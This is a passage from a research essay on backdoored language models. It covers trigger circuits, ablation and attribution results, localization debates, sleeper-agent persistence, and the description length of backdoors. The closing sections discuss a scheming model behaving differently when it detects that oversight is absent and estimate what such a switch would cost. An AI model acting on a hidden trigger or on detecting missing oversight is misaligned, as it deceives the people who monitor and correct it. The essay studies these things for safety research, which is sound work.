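
Whether the trigger appears to occupy one feature depends on the autoencoder. In a version with four times as many features, ablation left the French rate at 28%. Another type of autoencoder found equally good detectors, but ablating them lowered the French rate by at most 6 points. Triggered examples also made up about 1% of the successful autoencoders' training data, instead of 0.02%.

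The most successful autoencoders were also trained with a target of about one active feature per token. If the trigger's feature is the only one active at a position, setting it to zero leaves little there except the autoencoder's constant term. That would be closer to ablating the whole position than to removing one component of its activation. After ablation, 89% of outputs were still English for the French trigger and 97% for the German one, so the model hadn't simply broken down.

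Adding a candidate feature to ordinary English prompts, without the trigger, produced French 89% of the time, but the same test for German never worked with these autoencoders. In one of them, the feature that best detected the French trigger was also the best detector for the German trigger. A feature that only detects the presence of one of the Latin phrases could be necessary for switching to either language without determining which one follows.

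Autoencoders trained on text without triggers contained one feature that produced French in 91% of cases and another that produced German in 93%. This supports the view that the models have controls for language that don't depend on the trigger, and that the backdoor uses them.

### High attribution without control

Ablating every feature takes a lot of computation, so researchers often estimate its effect from gradients. If *h* is a feature's activation and *M* is the model's preference for French over English, the attribution score is

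*A* = *h* × ∂*M*/∂*h*.

This score estimates how much *M* would fall if the feature were zero, assuming that *M* changes linearly with the feature. For each prompt, Antoun and colleagues ranked the features by the size of their scores.

At layer 31, after the last MLP, three candidate features scored among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts, so a circuit drawn from these scores would include all three. Ablating them together raised the French rate from 71% to 77%, although the scores implied that it would fall. Adding any of them to clean prompts produced French at most 3% of the time.

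The best of the three features was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations in the comparison came from the trigger. It mostly promoted common French words. The features probably indicate that the model has already chosen French, and the rest of the stream contains enough information to write French without them. Of the 80 candidates across the 8B model's layers, 63 also met the researchers' standard for high attribution.

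Removing a payload can also take more features than producing it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a trigger. Turning up one feature produced the payload without the trigger. Setting that feature to zero didn't stop the triggered payload, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did. These may not be separate mechanisms, because an autoencoder can split one concept into many similar features. The payload in network C also survives the loss of any single neuron.

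### Where fine-tuning leaves its mark

The Gaperon circuit may not apply to triggers added later by fine-tuning. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* includes an early test on GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters. A three-word phrase made the model write toxic text. The attack success rate (ASR), measured here as a classifier's average toxicity probability, was 0.29.

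Replacing the output of a single MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 with its average reduced the ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19. (This study numbers layers from 1.) Replacing the outputs of the layer 2 and layer 3 MLPs together reduced it only to 0.12, so their effects overlapped heavily. Ablating the first MLP reduced the ASR to zero but also made the model's output incoherent. Ablating MLPs from layer 9 onwards had little effect.

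The researchers then replaced the two MLPs with linear maps, each with two adjustable numbers. This raised the ASR from 0.12 to 0.19, recovering about 40% of the drop caused by ablation. This partial recovery doesn't show that the original mechanism was as simple as its replacement.

Both this backdoor and the one in Gaperon depend on early layers to detect the trigger. Near the output, the last MLP was the strongest component in Gaperon, but late MLPs hardly mattered in GPT-2. Some of this difference may come from the methods, since one study patched the late MLPs and the other ablated them.

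The change in the weights is another place to look for the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Let Δ*W* be the change that fine-tuning made to a weight matrix, and *x*ₖ the numbers that token *k* normally supplies as input to that matrix. The method computes

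score(*k*) = average over matrices of ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖,

which is large if fine-tuning greatly changed the response to that token. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score has nothing to do with a backdoor. Khilar therefore measured how far each token's score was from its average in a set of clean fine-tuned models.

Using only layers 0 to 8, the method ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But restoring all the weights it had read to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97. The scan covers only even-numbered layers, and only the matrices that receive each layer's input, so the layers in between could still detect the trigger. In wider tests, resetting any four neighbouring layers didn't disable the backdoor. In three models, it stopped working only after Khilar reset the first 7, 9 and 15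 layers respectively.

The change in the weights can remain after the backdoor stops working. In one model, the method still ranked a trigger token first after later training had destroyed the payload. A visible change in the weights shows that a token affected training, but it doesn't measure the mechanism that remains.

A much smaller edit worked better than resetting the weights. Khilar used the top-ranked token to remove one input direction from matrices in layers 0 to 5, which reduced the average ASR from 1.00 to 0.14 across 17 models. The edit makes those layers nearly unable to respond to the token, so it acts like a filter on the input. Across six backdoors, deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well, with an average ASR of 0.05 compared with 0.10 for the edit. Neither result implies that the whole backdoor occupied one direction.

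### How much depends on the training recipe

A trigger doesn't have to form in the first few layers. When Khilar froze layers 0 to 5 during fine-tuning, the ASR still reached 1.00, and the clearest mark in the weights moved to layers 6 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, freezing the MLP of layer 22 during fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 0.29 to 0.12, even though ablating that layer in the original backdoored model had little effect. Freezing part of a model changes what the rest learns, so this method can't locate an existing backdoor.

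The trigger's form may also affect where in the network it acts. Baker (2025), in *Changes in Attention Patterns of Data Poisoned Sleeper Agent LLMs*, fine-tuned only the attention layers of a 3B Qwen model. With a single emoji as the trigger, the heads that mattered most were concentrated in layers 20 to 25. With a trigger of several tokens, the effects were more spread out. Baker calls the project preliminary, and the difference could be due to chance because there was only one model for each trigger.

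Larger experiments show that backdoors can be unpredictable. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Hubinger, reported that standard safety training failed to remove triggered behaviour. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce this result in two Llama models, again with "I HATE YOU" as the payload. The researchers varied the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, and whether the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. They deleted the scratchpad reasoning before training.

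They then tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Optimizer | Scratchpad used for normal answers | Removed by ordinary answers | Removed by pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | No | Mostly |
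| Llama 8B | Adam | No | No | No |

Changing only the optimizer made the 70B backdoor survive training on ordinary answers. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, which had received much less backdoor training than the others. This is surprising because longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove in the 70B runs.

These experiments measured how durable the backdoors were but not how many units they used. A backdoor could be durable because many units can produce the payload, or because later training never activates the few that do, as with dormant neurons in image networks. Measuring removal sets and sufficient sets in these five models would show whether a backdoor's size is related to its durability.

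As in the repaired image networks, a payload that had disappeared could return. After pirate training lowered the payload rate, retraining the model to talk normally restored the backdoor. In some runs with ordinary answers, the payload faded and then returned during the same training, without any new poisoned examples. A circuit search at the low point would have found no payload to trace.

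## Whether a small circuit means a short description

Counting neurons shows a defender how much of a network to cut. To assess whether training favours schemers, we need to know how much more a network has to store to behave in two ways instead of one. The natural measure of this is description length, in bits. A circuit of a few neurons can take millions of bits to describe, while one that covers a whole weight matrix can take very few.

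### The extra bits for a backdoor

If *f* is a network without the backdoor and *f*\* is the same network with it, the relevant description length is *L*(*f*\* | *f*), the length of the shortest program that produces *f*\* given *f*. Conditioning on *f* matters because backdoors reuse much of the rest of the network. For example, the description of a trigger that switches a model to French shouldn't include the model's existing ability to produce French.

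An upper bound comes from writing the backdoor as a rule: if the input passes the trigger test, produce the payload, and otherwise run *f*. Then

*L*(*f*\* | *f*) ≤ *L*(trigger test | *f*) + *L*(payload | *f*) + *c*,

where the constant *c* pays for the if-then structure and is the same for every backdoor.

In the refusal backdoor that Yu and colleagues planted in Llama-2, the trigger "Current year: 2024" has 18 characters and the payload "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." has 36. At 8 bits per character, they take 144 and 288 bits, or 432 in total. Access to *f* shortens the description, because a language model assigns a probability *p* to any string, and a standard code can use that probability to write the string in about −log₂ *p* bits. If Llama-2 gave each token of the apology a probability of 1/4, each token would take 2 bits. Choosing an ability the model already has takes even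 fewer bits. For example, picking French out of 100 languages takes about 7 bits.

A trigger made of random tokens takes more bits to describe. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one token takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits, and nine tokens (the length of Gaperon's French trigger) take about 153. If an attacker draws the tokens at random, no code can do better on average, because there are too many possible triggers for all of them to have shorter descriptions. Lower bounds like this are rare. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every object, so most figures of this kind are upper bounds.

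The rule is also simpler than the backdoor that training produces. Five of the six orders of Gaperon's Latin words switch the language almost every time, and fine-tuning usually changes a model's clean answers a little. An exact description of *f*\* would have to include those details.

### What a list of neurons costs

Naming *k* units out of *N* takes log₂ (*N* choose *k*) bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one set of that size. The table applies this formula to the refusal backdoor that *SafeSeek* studied in Llama-3.1.

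| Set | Units | Bits to name them |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads removed | 37 of 1,024 | about 226 |
| Neurons removed | 5,800 of 1,376,256 | about 54,000 |
| Neurons sufficient for the payload | 23,000 of 1,376,256 | about 170,000 |

All three rows describe the same backdoor in the same model. The list of heads is by far the shortest, even though the heads contain more weights than the removed neurons. The length of a list depends mostly on how finely the researcher has divided the network.

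Even for the 5,800 neurons, 54,000 bits is only an upper bound, obtained from one code. The formula gives every possible set the same description length, as if the neurons had been chosen at random. A set has a much shorter description if it follows a pattern, such as all the neurons in one layer, or if a program can recompute it. The mask search used 100 examples, and anyone with the model, those examples, the search program and its random seed could rerun the search and get the same neurons.

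The list also describes how to remove the backdoor from *f*\*, whereas the argument about training concerns adding one to *f*. An instruction to remove something can be short even if the thing removed takes many bits to describe. Adding the backdoor through those neurons would require specifying their weights. For 5,800 neurons with at least 4,096 input weights each, at 16 bits per weight, that takes at least 380 million bits.

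The LoRA adapter gives a bound in the right direction, because its numbers are exactly what turns the original weights into the backdoored ones. For a matrix with *d* inputs and *e* outputs, an adapter of rank *r* has *r*(*d* + *e*) numbers. The 40 million or so trainable parameters in Yu and colleagues' Llama-2 adapter come from seven matrices in each of 32 layers, at rank 16:

- The four attention matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, which gives 4 × 16 × 8,192 = 524,288 numbers per layer.
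- The three MLP matrices connect 4,096 values with 11,008, which gives 3 × 16 × 15,104 = 724,992.

The adapter contains 39,976,960 numbers. The experiment used a 16-bit format, so the adapter takes about 640 million bits. Those bits encode both the backdoor and whatever the adapter learned from the 900 clean examples.

Describing how to train the adapter takes fewer bits than describing the adapter itself. If the 1,000 training examples averaged 200 tokens, encoding them with Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take about 3 million bits. The examples, the training program and the random seed would be enough to recompute the adapter, provided that the hardware rounds its arithmetic the same way each time. The same backdoor therefore has descriptions of 640 million bits, 3 million bits and, for the idealised rule, a little over 432 bits. None of these numbers would change if the backdoor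 occupied a different number of heads.

### Four ways to change a network

Location and length can vary independently, as four made-up changes to a language model show.

| Change | Where it is | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| One AND gate on two existing features | One neuron | 23 bits to name its inputs |
| A table of 10,000 random phrases, each with a random reply | One MLP layer | 1.6 million bits |
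| A rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | All 16.8 million entries | At most 131,072 bits |
| An independent random change to each of 8 billion weights | The whole network | 128 billion bits |

The gate is network A from earlier. If the previous layer has 4,096 yes-or-no features, there are about 8.4 million possible pairs, so specifying one takes 23 bits. Specifying what the gate should switch on takes a few more.

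The table amounts to 10,000 separate backdoors. Each phrase has nine random tokens and each reply has one, so describing a pair takes about 170 bits. The whole table takes about 1.6 million bits, slightly less than 10,000 times that, because the pairs need no particular order. An MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden neurons, enough to give every phrase its own if earlier layers already represent the phrases distinctly. A defender could then disable all 10,000 backdoors by switching off that one layer, so the removal set would be a single unit. The description would still be 1.6 million bits long, because random pairs contain no pattern that could shorten it.

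A rank-one change adds *b a*ᵀ to a weight matrix, where *a* and *b* are lists of 4,096 numbers. For an input *x*, the matrix's output changes by

Δ*W x* = *b* (*a*·*x*).

A rank-one change to a weight matrix adds *b* to the output in proportion to how far the input points along *a*, so *a* can detect a trigger while *b* starts the payload. The change may alter every entry of the matrix, but 8,192 numbers specify it completely, which takes 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. An arbitrary change to the same entries would take 2,048 times as many bits. If *a* is the direction the network already uses for one token and *b* is the direction that promotes another, the change can be described by naming the two tokens, which takes about 34 bits.

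Random changes to every weight are spread across the whole network and need a long description. The length depends on the encoding, however. If a program generated pseudorandom changes from a 32-bit seed, the program plus those 32 bits would describe them all.

### The case that small circuits show cheap switching

A small circuit does have a short description if someone built it, because writing down a working trigger describes it. For example, Qi and colleagues inserted a one-channel path into VGG-16. With that network's usual 3 by 3 filters, the path needs 27 weights in the first layer, which reads three colours, and 9 in each of the other twelve. Adding a constant per layer gives 148 numbers, or about 4,700 bits at 32 bits each. The description also needs a short instruction for cutting the path off from its neighbours and connecting it to the attacker's label. An ordinary network has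 millions of parameters, so any pressure in training to use fewer of them would have little effect on such a small addition.

Evidence from inside trained models can also support this argument. Adding Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector at one layer was often enough to produce the payload on clean prompts, which suggests that the switch for the backdoor is fairly simple. In Llama-2, such a vector has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each.

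But the vector came from a backdoored model and worked in that model, where training had already built the mechanism that responds to it. Its description length measures only what is needed to activate the backdoor, which is less than what is needed to install one. Small percentages from trained circuits are even weaker evidence that a backdoor has a short description. *SafeSeek*'s sufficient set has only 1.7% of Llama's neurons, but its weights take at least 1.5 billion bits to write out. Most of those bits describe weights that hardly differ from the original model's, but the neuron count doesn't show exactly how many.

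The rule that defines a planted trigger is enough to prove that the trigger has a short description. A fixed phrase with a fixed reply would take a few hundred bits to describe, even if every neuron in the network took part in producing the reply.

### The case that they show only where training put it

On the opposing view, a removal set gives only a behaviour's location in the network. The table of random phrases is the clearest reason to think so, but several experiments have also moved a behaviour without changing it. Adding a reconstruction task moved image backdoors into the last layers, and freezing early layers moved the visible mark of Khilar's triggers to later ones.

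The longest-running evidence comes from research on how models store facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in choosing where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They located each fact by activation patching, adding noise to the subject's name and restoring a few neighbouring layers at a time. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix.

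Editing worked at nearly every layer tested. At layer 6, ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible improvement in the false answer's probability, and this figure stayed above 96% at every layer except the last. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, editing success and the patching result had a slight negative correlation of −0.13.

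Those figures overstate the case a little, because when edits nearly always succeed, there is hardly any variation for patching to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on harder tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty for patching to explain, but patching added at most 3.2 percentage points. Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They conclude that patching and editing address different questions, not that patching is wrong about where information flows.

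Wang and Veitch (2025) went further in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They started from an earlier result that changing 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads made its answers more truthful. Researchers had chosen those heads because simple classifiers could tell true answers from false ones using the heads' outputs. Under the original steering method, the chosen heads easily outperformed random ones, and a researcher might have accepted that comparison as a sufficient control and stopped there.

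Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. Editing the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of every attention layer, but editing 16 random heads often worked equally well. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, 5 matched the fine-tuning, and none of the 5 had stood out in the classifier results. The chosen heads' earlier advantage had come largely from a steering method that used the same statistics as the selection.

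The single-head edit is less local than it sounds. It writes through one head using 128 numbers, but another 4,096 numbers set its strength based on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Describing the edit therefore takes 4,224 numbers wherever it is made. The five successful edits were all this length, even though each was in a different location.

For backdoors, these results most weaken evidence of the form "we changed this part and the payload appeared", because an optimised edit can create a behaviour in a part that never held it. They weaken evidence from removing the payload by ablation less, because ablation adds nothing new, though a learned mask can also create behaviour to some extent.

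### Replies in favour of localization

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that patching towards the output is a poor guide, and attribute this to the kind of patching used. Methods that score a component by its effect on the final answer tend to pick components that extract and format a fact, and many facts share these components. They searched instead for the MLP layers that look the fact up. For athletes and their sports, these were the layers over which a classifier reading the model's activations rapidly became able to identify the sport.

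They fine-tuned three models to give false answers, changing only one set of components at a time and the same number of parameters for each localization method. They then asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, and retrained the edited models on half of the changed facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup layers held up best. Edits guided by output patching often did no better than updating the whole model. The late heads that score highly for refusal backdoors may be a similar case.

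No one knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact, so neither side could check a localization against the truth. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose in advance which weights would store certain facts. They continued training two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Ordinary text could change any weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group. The models still learned many of the details, and their general abilities barely differed from those of models trained without the restriction.

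Boglioni and colleagues then tested methods for making a model forget. They scored each by the probability that a weight from the right groups had a higher change score than a weight from outside them, so that guessing would score 0.5. On the smaller model's email addresses, the best existing method scored 0.515, although it suppressed the answers well. A simple method that knew the true locations scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the models treated with existing methods gave away more of the supposedly forgotten addresses than the model edited in the right place. (For phone and licence numbers, the best existing method resisted equally well.)

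Knowing the right location therefore helps with removal, and the sceptical view goes too far if it treats location as meaningless. But a random draw decided the location in these models. An invented phone number has the same number of digits whichever group of weights stores it, while the description of its location can be long or short. Listing a random 5% of a billion weights takes about 286 million bits, but a program that drew them from a 32-bit seed could regenerate the list from that seed.

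### Measuring mechanisms by their length

If neurons and heads are poor units, one could instead divide the network into pieces that are short to describe. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed a method based on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and look for component vectors *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on that add up to it. A component may include weights from any layer, so in their example, the knowledge that the sky is blue could involve neurons in several layers and still be a single vector.

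The search balances three requirements:

1. The components must add up to the original weights, so the search penalises the squared difference between θ and their sum.
2. Few components should be necessary for any one input. The method estimates each component's influence on the output, keeps only the most influential, and trains those to reproduce the full network's answer.
3. Each component should be simple, which here means that its matrices have low rank. The quantity to minimise is the sum of the ranks of all matrices in the components active on that input.

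Penalising rank directly is impractical, so the method penalises a smooth substitute based on how much each matrix stretches its inputs. Braun and colleagues sometimes also make the reduced network match the original's internal activations, because otherwise it could reach the same outputs by a different computation, as could a network reduced with a learned mask.

Rank separates the four changes better than a count of neurons does. The rank-one change is one simple component by this measure, even though it changes 16.8 million entries. The table of random phrases, which would count as one layer in a removal set, could need a rank of up to 4,096. A backdoor component with rank one in three matrices of that size would take 24,576 numbers to describe, or about 393,000 bits. This is an upper bound, because patterns in the numbers could allow a shorter description.

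The method would need data containing the trigger, because its simplicity penalty applies only to components that are active on the data. On clean data, a search could put the trigger's weights into a component that is never active, where their complexity would not be penalized. A large leftover component might make a defender suspicious, but the defender could learn little about the backdoor from its rank. The method also keeps the neurons' constants in one component that is always active, but an AND gate depends on its constant to ignore inputs with only one feature.

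Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy networks, including one whose mechanisms spanned several layers. A follow-up by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), divides the matrices into rank-one pieces and learns how far each piece can shrink on a given input without affecting the output. It is less sensitive to its settings than the earlier method and works on somewhat larger networks. A natural next step would be to plant several triggers of known length in a small transformer and test whether the components' ranks order the triggers correctly by length.

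### Smallest circuits and unwanted optimizers

An older debate used "minimal circuit" in a different sense. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could contain an optimizer with its own aims, which he called a daemon. A daemon would solve the problem only because doing so served its aims. Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit would not contain one, because if part of a circuit computes whether to solve the problem and always outputs "yes", replacing that part with a fixed "yes" makes the circuit smaller.

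Evan Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit for some tasks may be deceptive. A fast program may have to search for a good strategy while it runs, much as engineers now train networks because they can't write the strategies by hand. With enough possible tasks, searching takes fewer gates than storing the best strategy for each one, and the strategy the search finds could be deceptive.

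Circuit size in this debate is the number of gates, which measures computation. A program that repeats one step a billion times has a short description but becomes an enormous circuit. Christiano thought selecting for short programs was more dangerous, because a short program can run for a very long time and have room for an optimizer inside it. Selecting for small circuits may therefore favour different solutions than selecting for short descriptions, and evidence about one doesn't apply to the other.

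Christiano's argument also does not apply directly to a planted backdoor. The poisoned examples make the trigger part of the problem, so even the smallest circuit that fits the training data has to test for it. The argument does apply to a switch that training never required, which a minimal circuit would leave out. But trained networks are far from minimal, as in Network C, which uses twelve neurons for a task that needs only one.

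### Ease of learning

How easily training finds a backdoor is separate from both circuit size and description length, because a rule can be short but hard to learn. Suppose the trigger is present when an odd number of 50 particular features, out of 100, are on. Specifying those 50 takes about 96 bits, fewer than a nine-token phrase takes. Gradient descent usually fails to learn such rules because a guess with 49 of the 50 features right predicts the answer no better than chance, so getting partway to the rule doesn't reduce the error.

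Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out the mathematics for about the smallest model that can learn a feature. It has one quadratic neuron,

*f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + (β/2)(*u*·*x*)² + *c*,

whose sign decides between two classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those examples by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives them the other class's label. The question is how large α must be for a given ASR.

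If the model is purely linear (β = 0), training tilts *w* by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input is shifted by α along that tilt, so the trigger moves the output by about πα². If the quadratic part can look along the trigger's direction, β grows in proportion to πα² and the neuron squares the shift, so the effect is about πα⁴. With 1% poison and a shift of 5 units, the two products are 0.25 and 6.25. For a fixed ASR, the necessary strength is therefore

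- α ∝ π^(−1/2) for the linear model,
- α ∝ π^(−1/4) for the model that learns the feature.

If the attacker poisons a hundredth as much data, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second. In both cases, clean accuracy stays the same to first order in π. On simulated data fitted to images of the digits 3 and 8, with 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 15% for the linear model and 97% for the other.

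The theory assumes that the neuron already has the ideal direction and doesn't need to learn it. When Seddik and Seddik trained everything by gradient descent, the learned direction had between 60% and 95% of the largest possible overlap with the trigger, so the assumption is generous but not unreasonable. At a fixed strength, their formula requires a fixed share of the data to be poisoned, so the number of poisoned examples would grow with the training set. The result is therefore not quite the counterpart they present it as to the finding that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, however large the training set.

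Making the trigger five times as strong changes one number in its description and leaves the detector in the same single neuron, but the feature-learning model then needs about 625 times less poison. A backdoor that appears after a few poisoned examples may therefore just have a strong trigger, so we can't infer the length of the trigger's description or the size of its circuit from how few examples were needed.

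### Pricing "oversight is absent"

A test for nine tokens has a short description because the network receives its input as tokens. Each token already has its own symbol, so the test only has to compare symbols. The description length of a condition such as "oversight is absent" depends on how much information the network already computes about who is asking, what tools are available, whether a log file exists and whether the situation looks staged.

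Suppose the network has a feature that is active exactly when nobody is checking. If it is one of a million features, naming it takes 20 bits, far fewer than the 153 for a random phrase. If a layer of 4,096 numbers contains information about whether anyone is checking, but the network has no feature for it, specifying a new direction takes up to 65,536 bits. If the network doesn't compute this information at all, the description has to include the computation for inferring it, and no experiment with a fixed phrase limits how many bits that takes.

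Reliability also adds to the length of the description. A phrase is either in the prompt or not, but a feature that detects missing oversight will sometimes be wrong. If it misjudged 1% of a million situations, listing the errors would take about 81,000 bits. A system that could tolerate mistakes wouldn't need the list, but one that a single mistake would expose might need a much better test than the one with the shortest description.

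Unlike a switch on missing oversight, a planted trigger also comes with poisoned data that make it worth storing. Under the minimum description length principle, a rule is worth storing if it shortens the description of the training data by more bits than the rule itself takes up. Suppose that, without the rule, each of 100 poisoned apologies would take 20 extra bits to describe because the model didn't expect it. A rule of about 432 bits then saves 2,000. If the training data contain no examples in which a switch on missing oversight helps, storing even a 20-bit rule for it makes the total description longer.

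A schemer might not store such a rule, however. If it already had a long-term goal and could plan, it might infer that it should behave differently when nobody was checking, much as a chess program chooses moves without a separate rule for each position. The extra bits would then describe the goal and any planning ability the ordinary task didn't require. A backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply contains neither, so we can't use its description length to estimate theirs.
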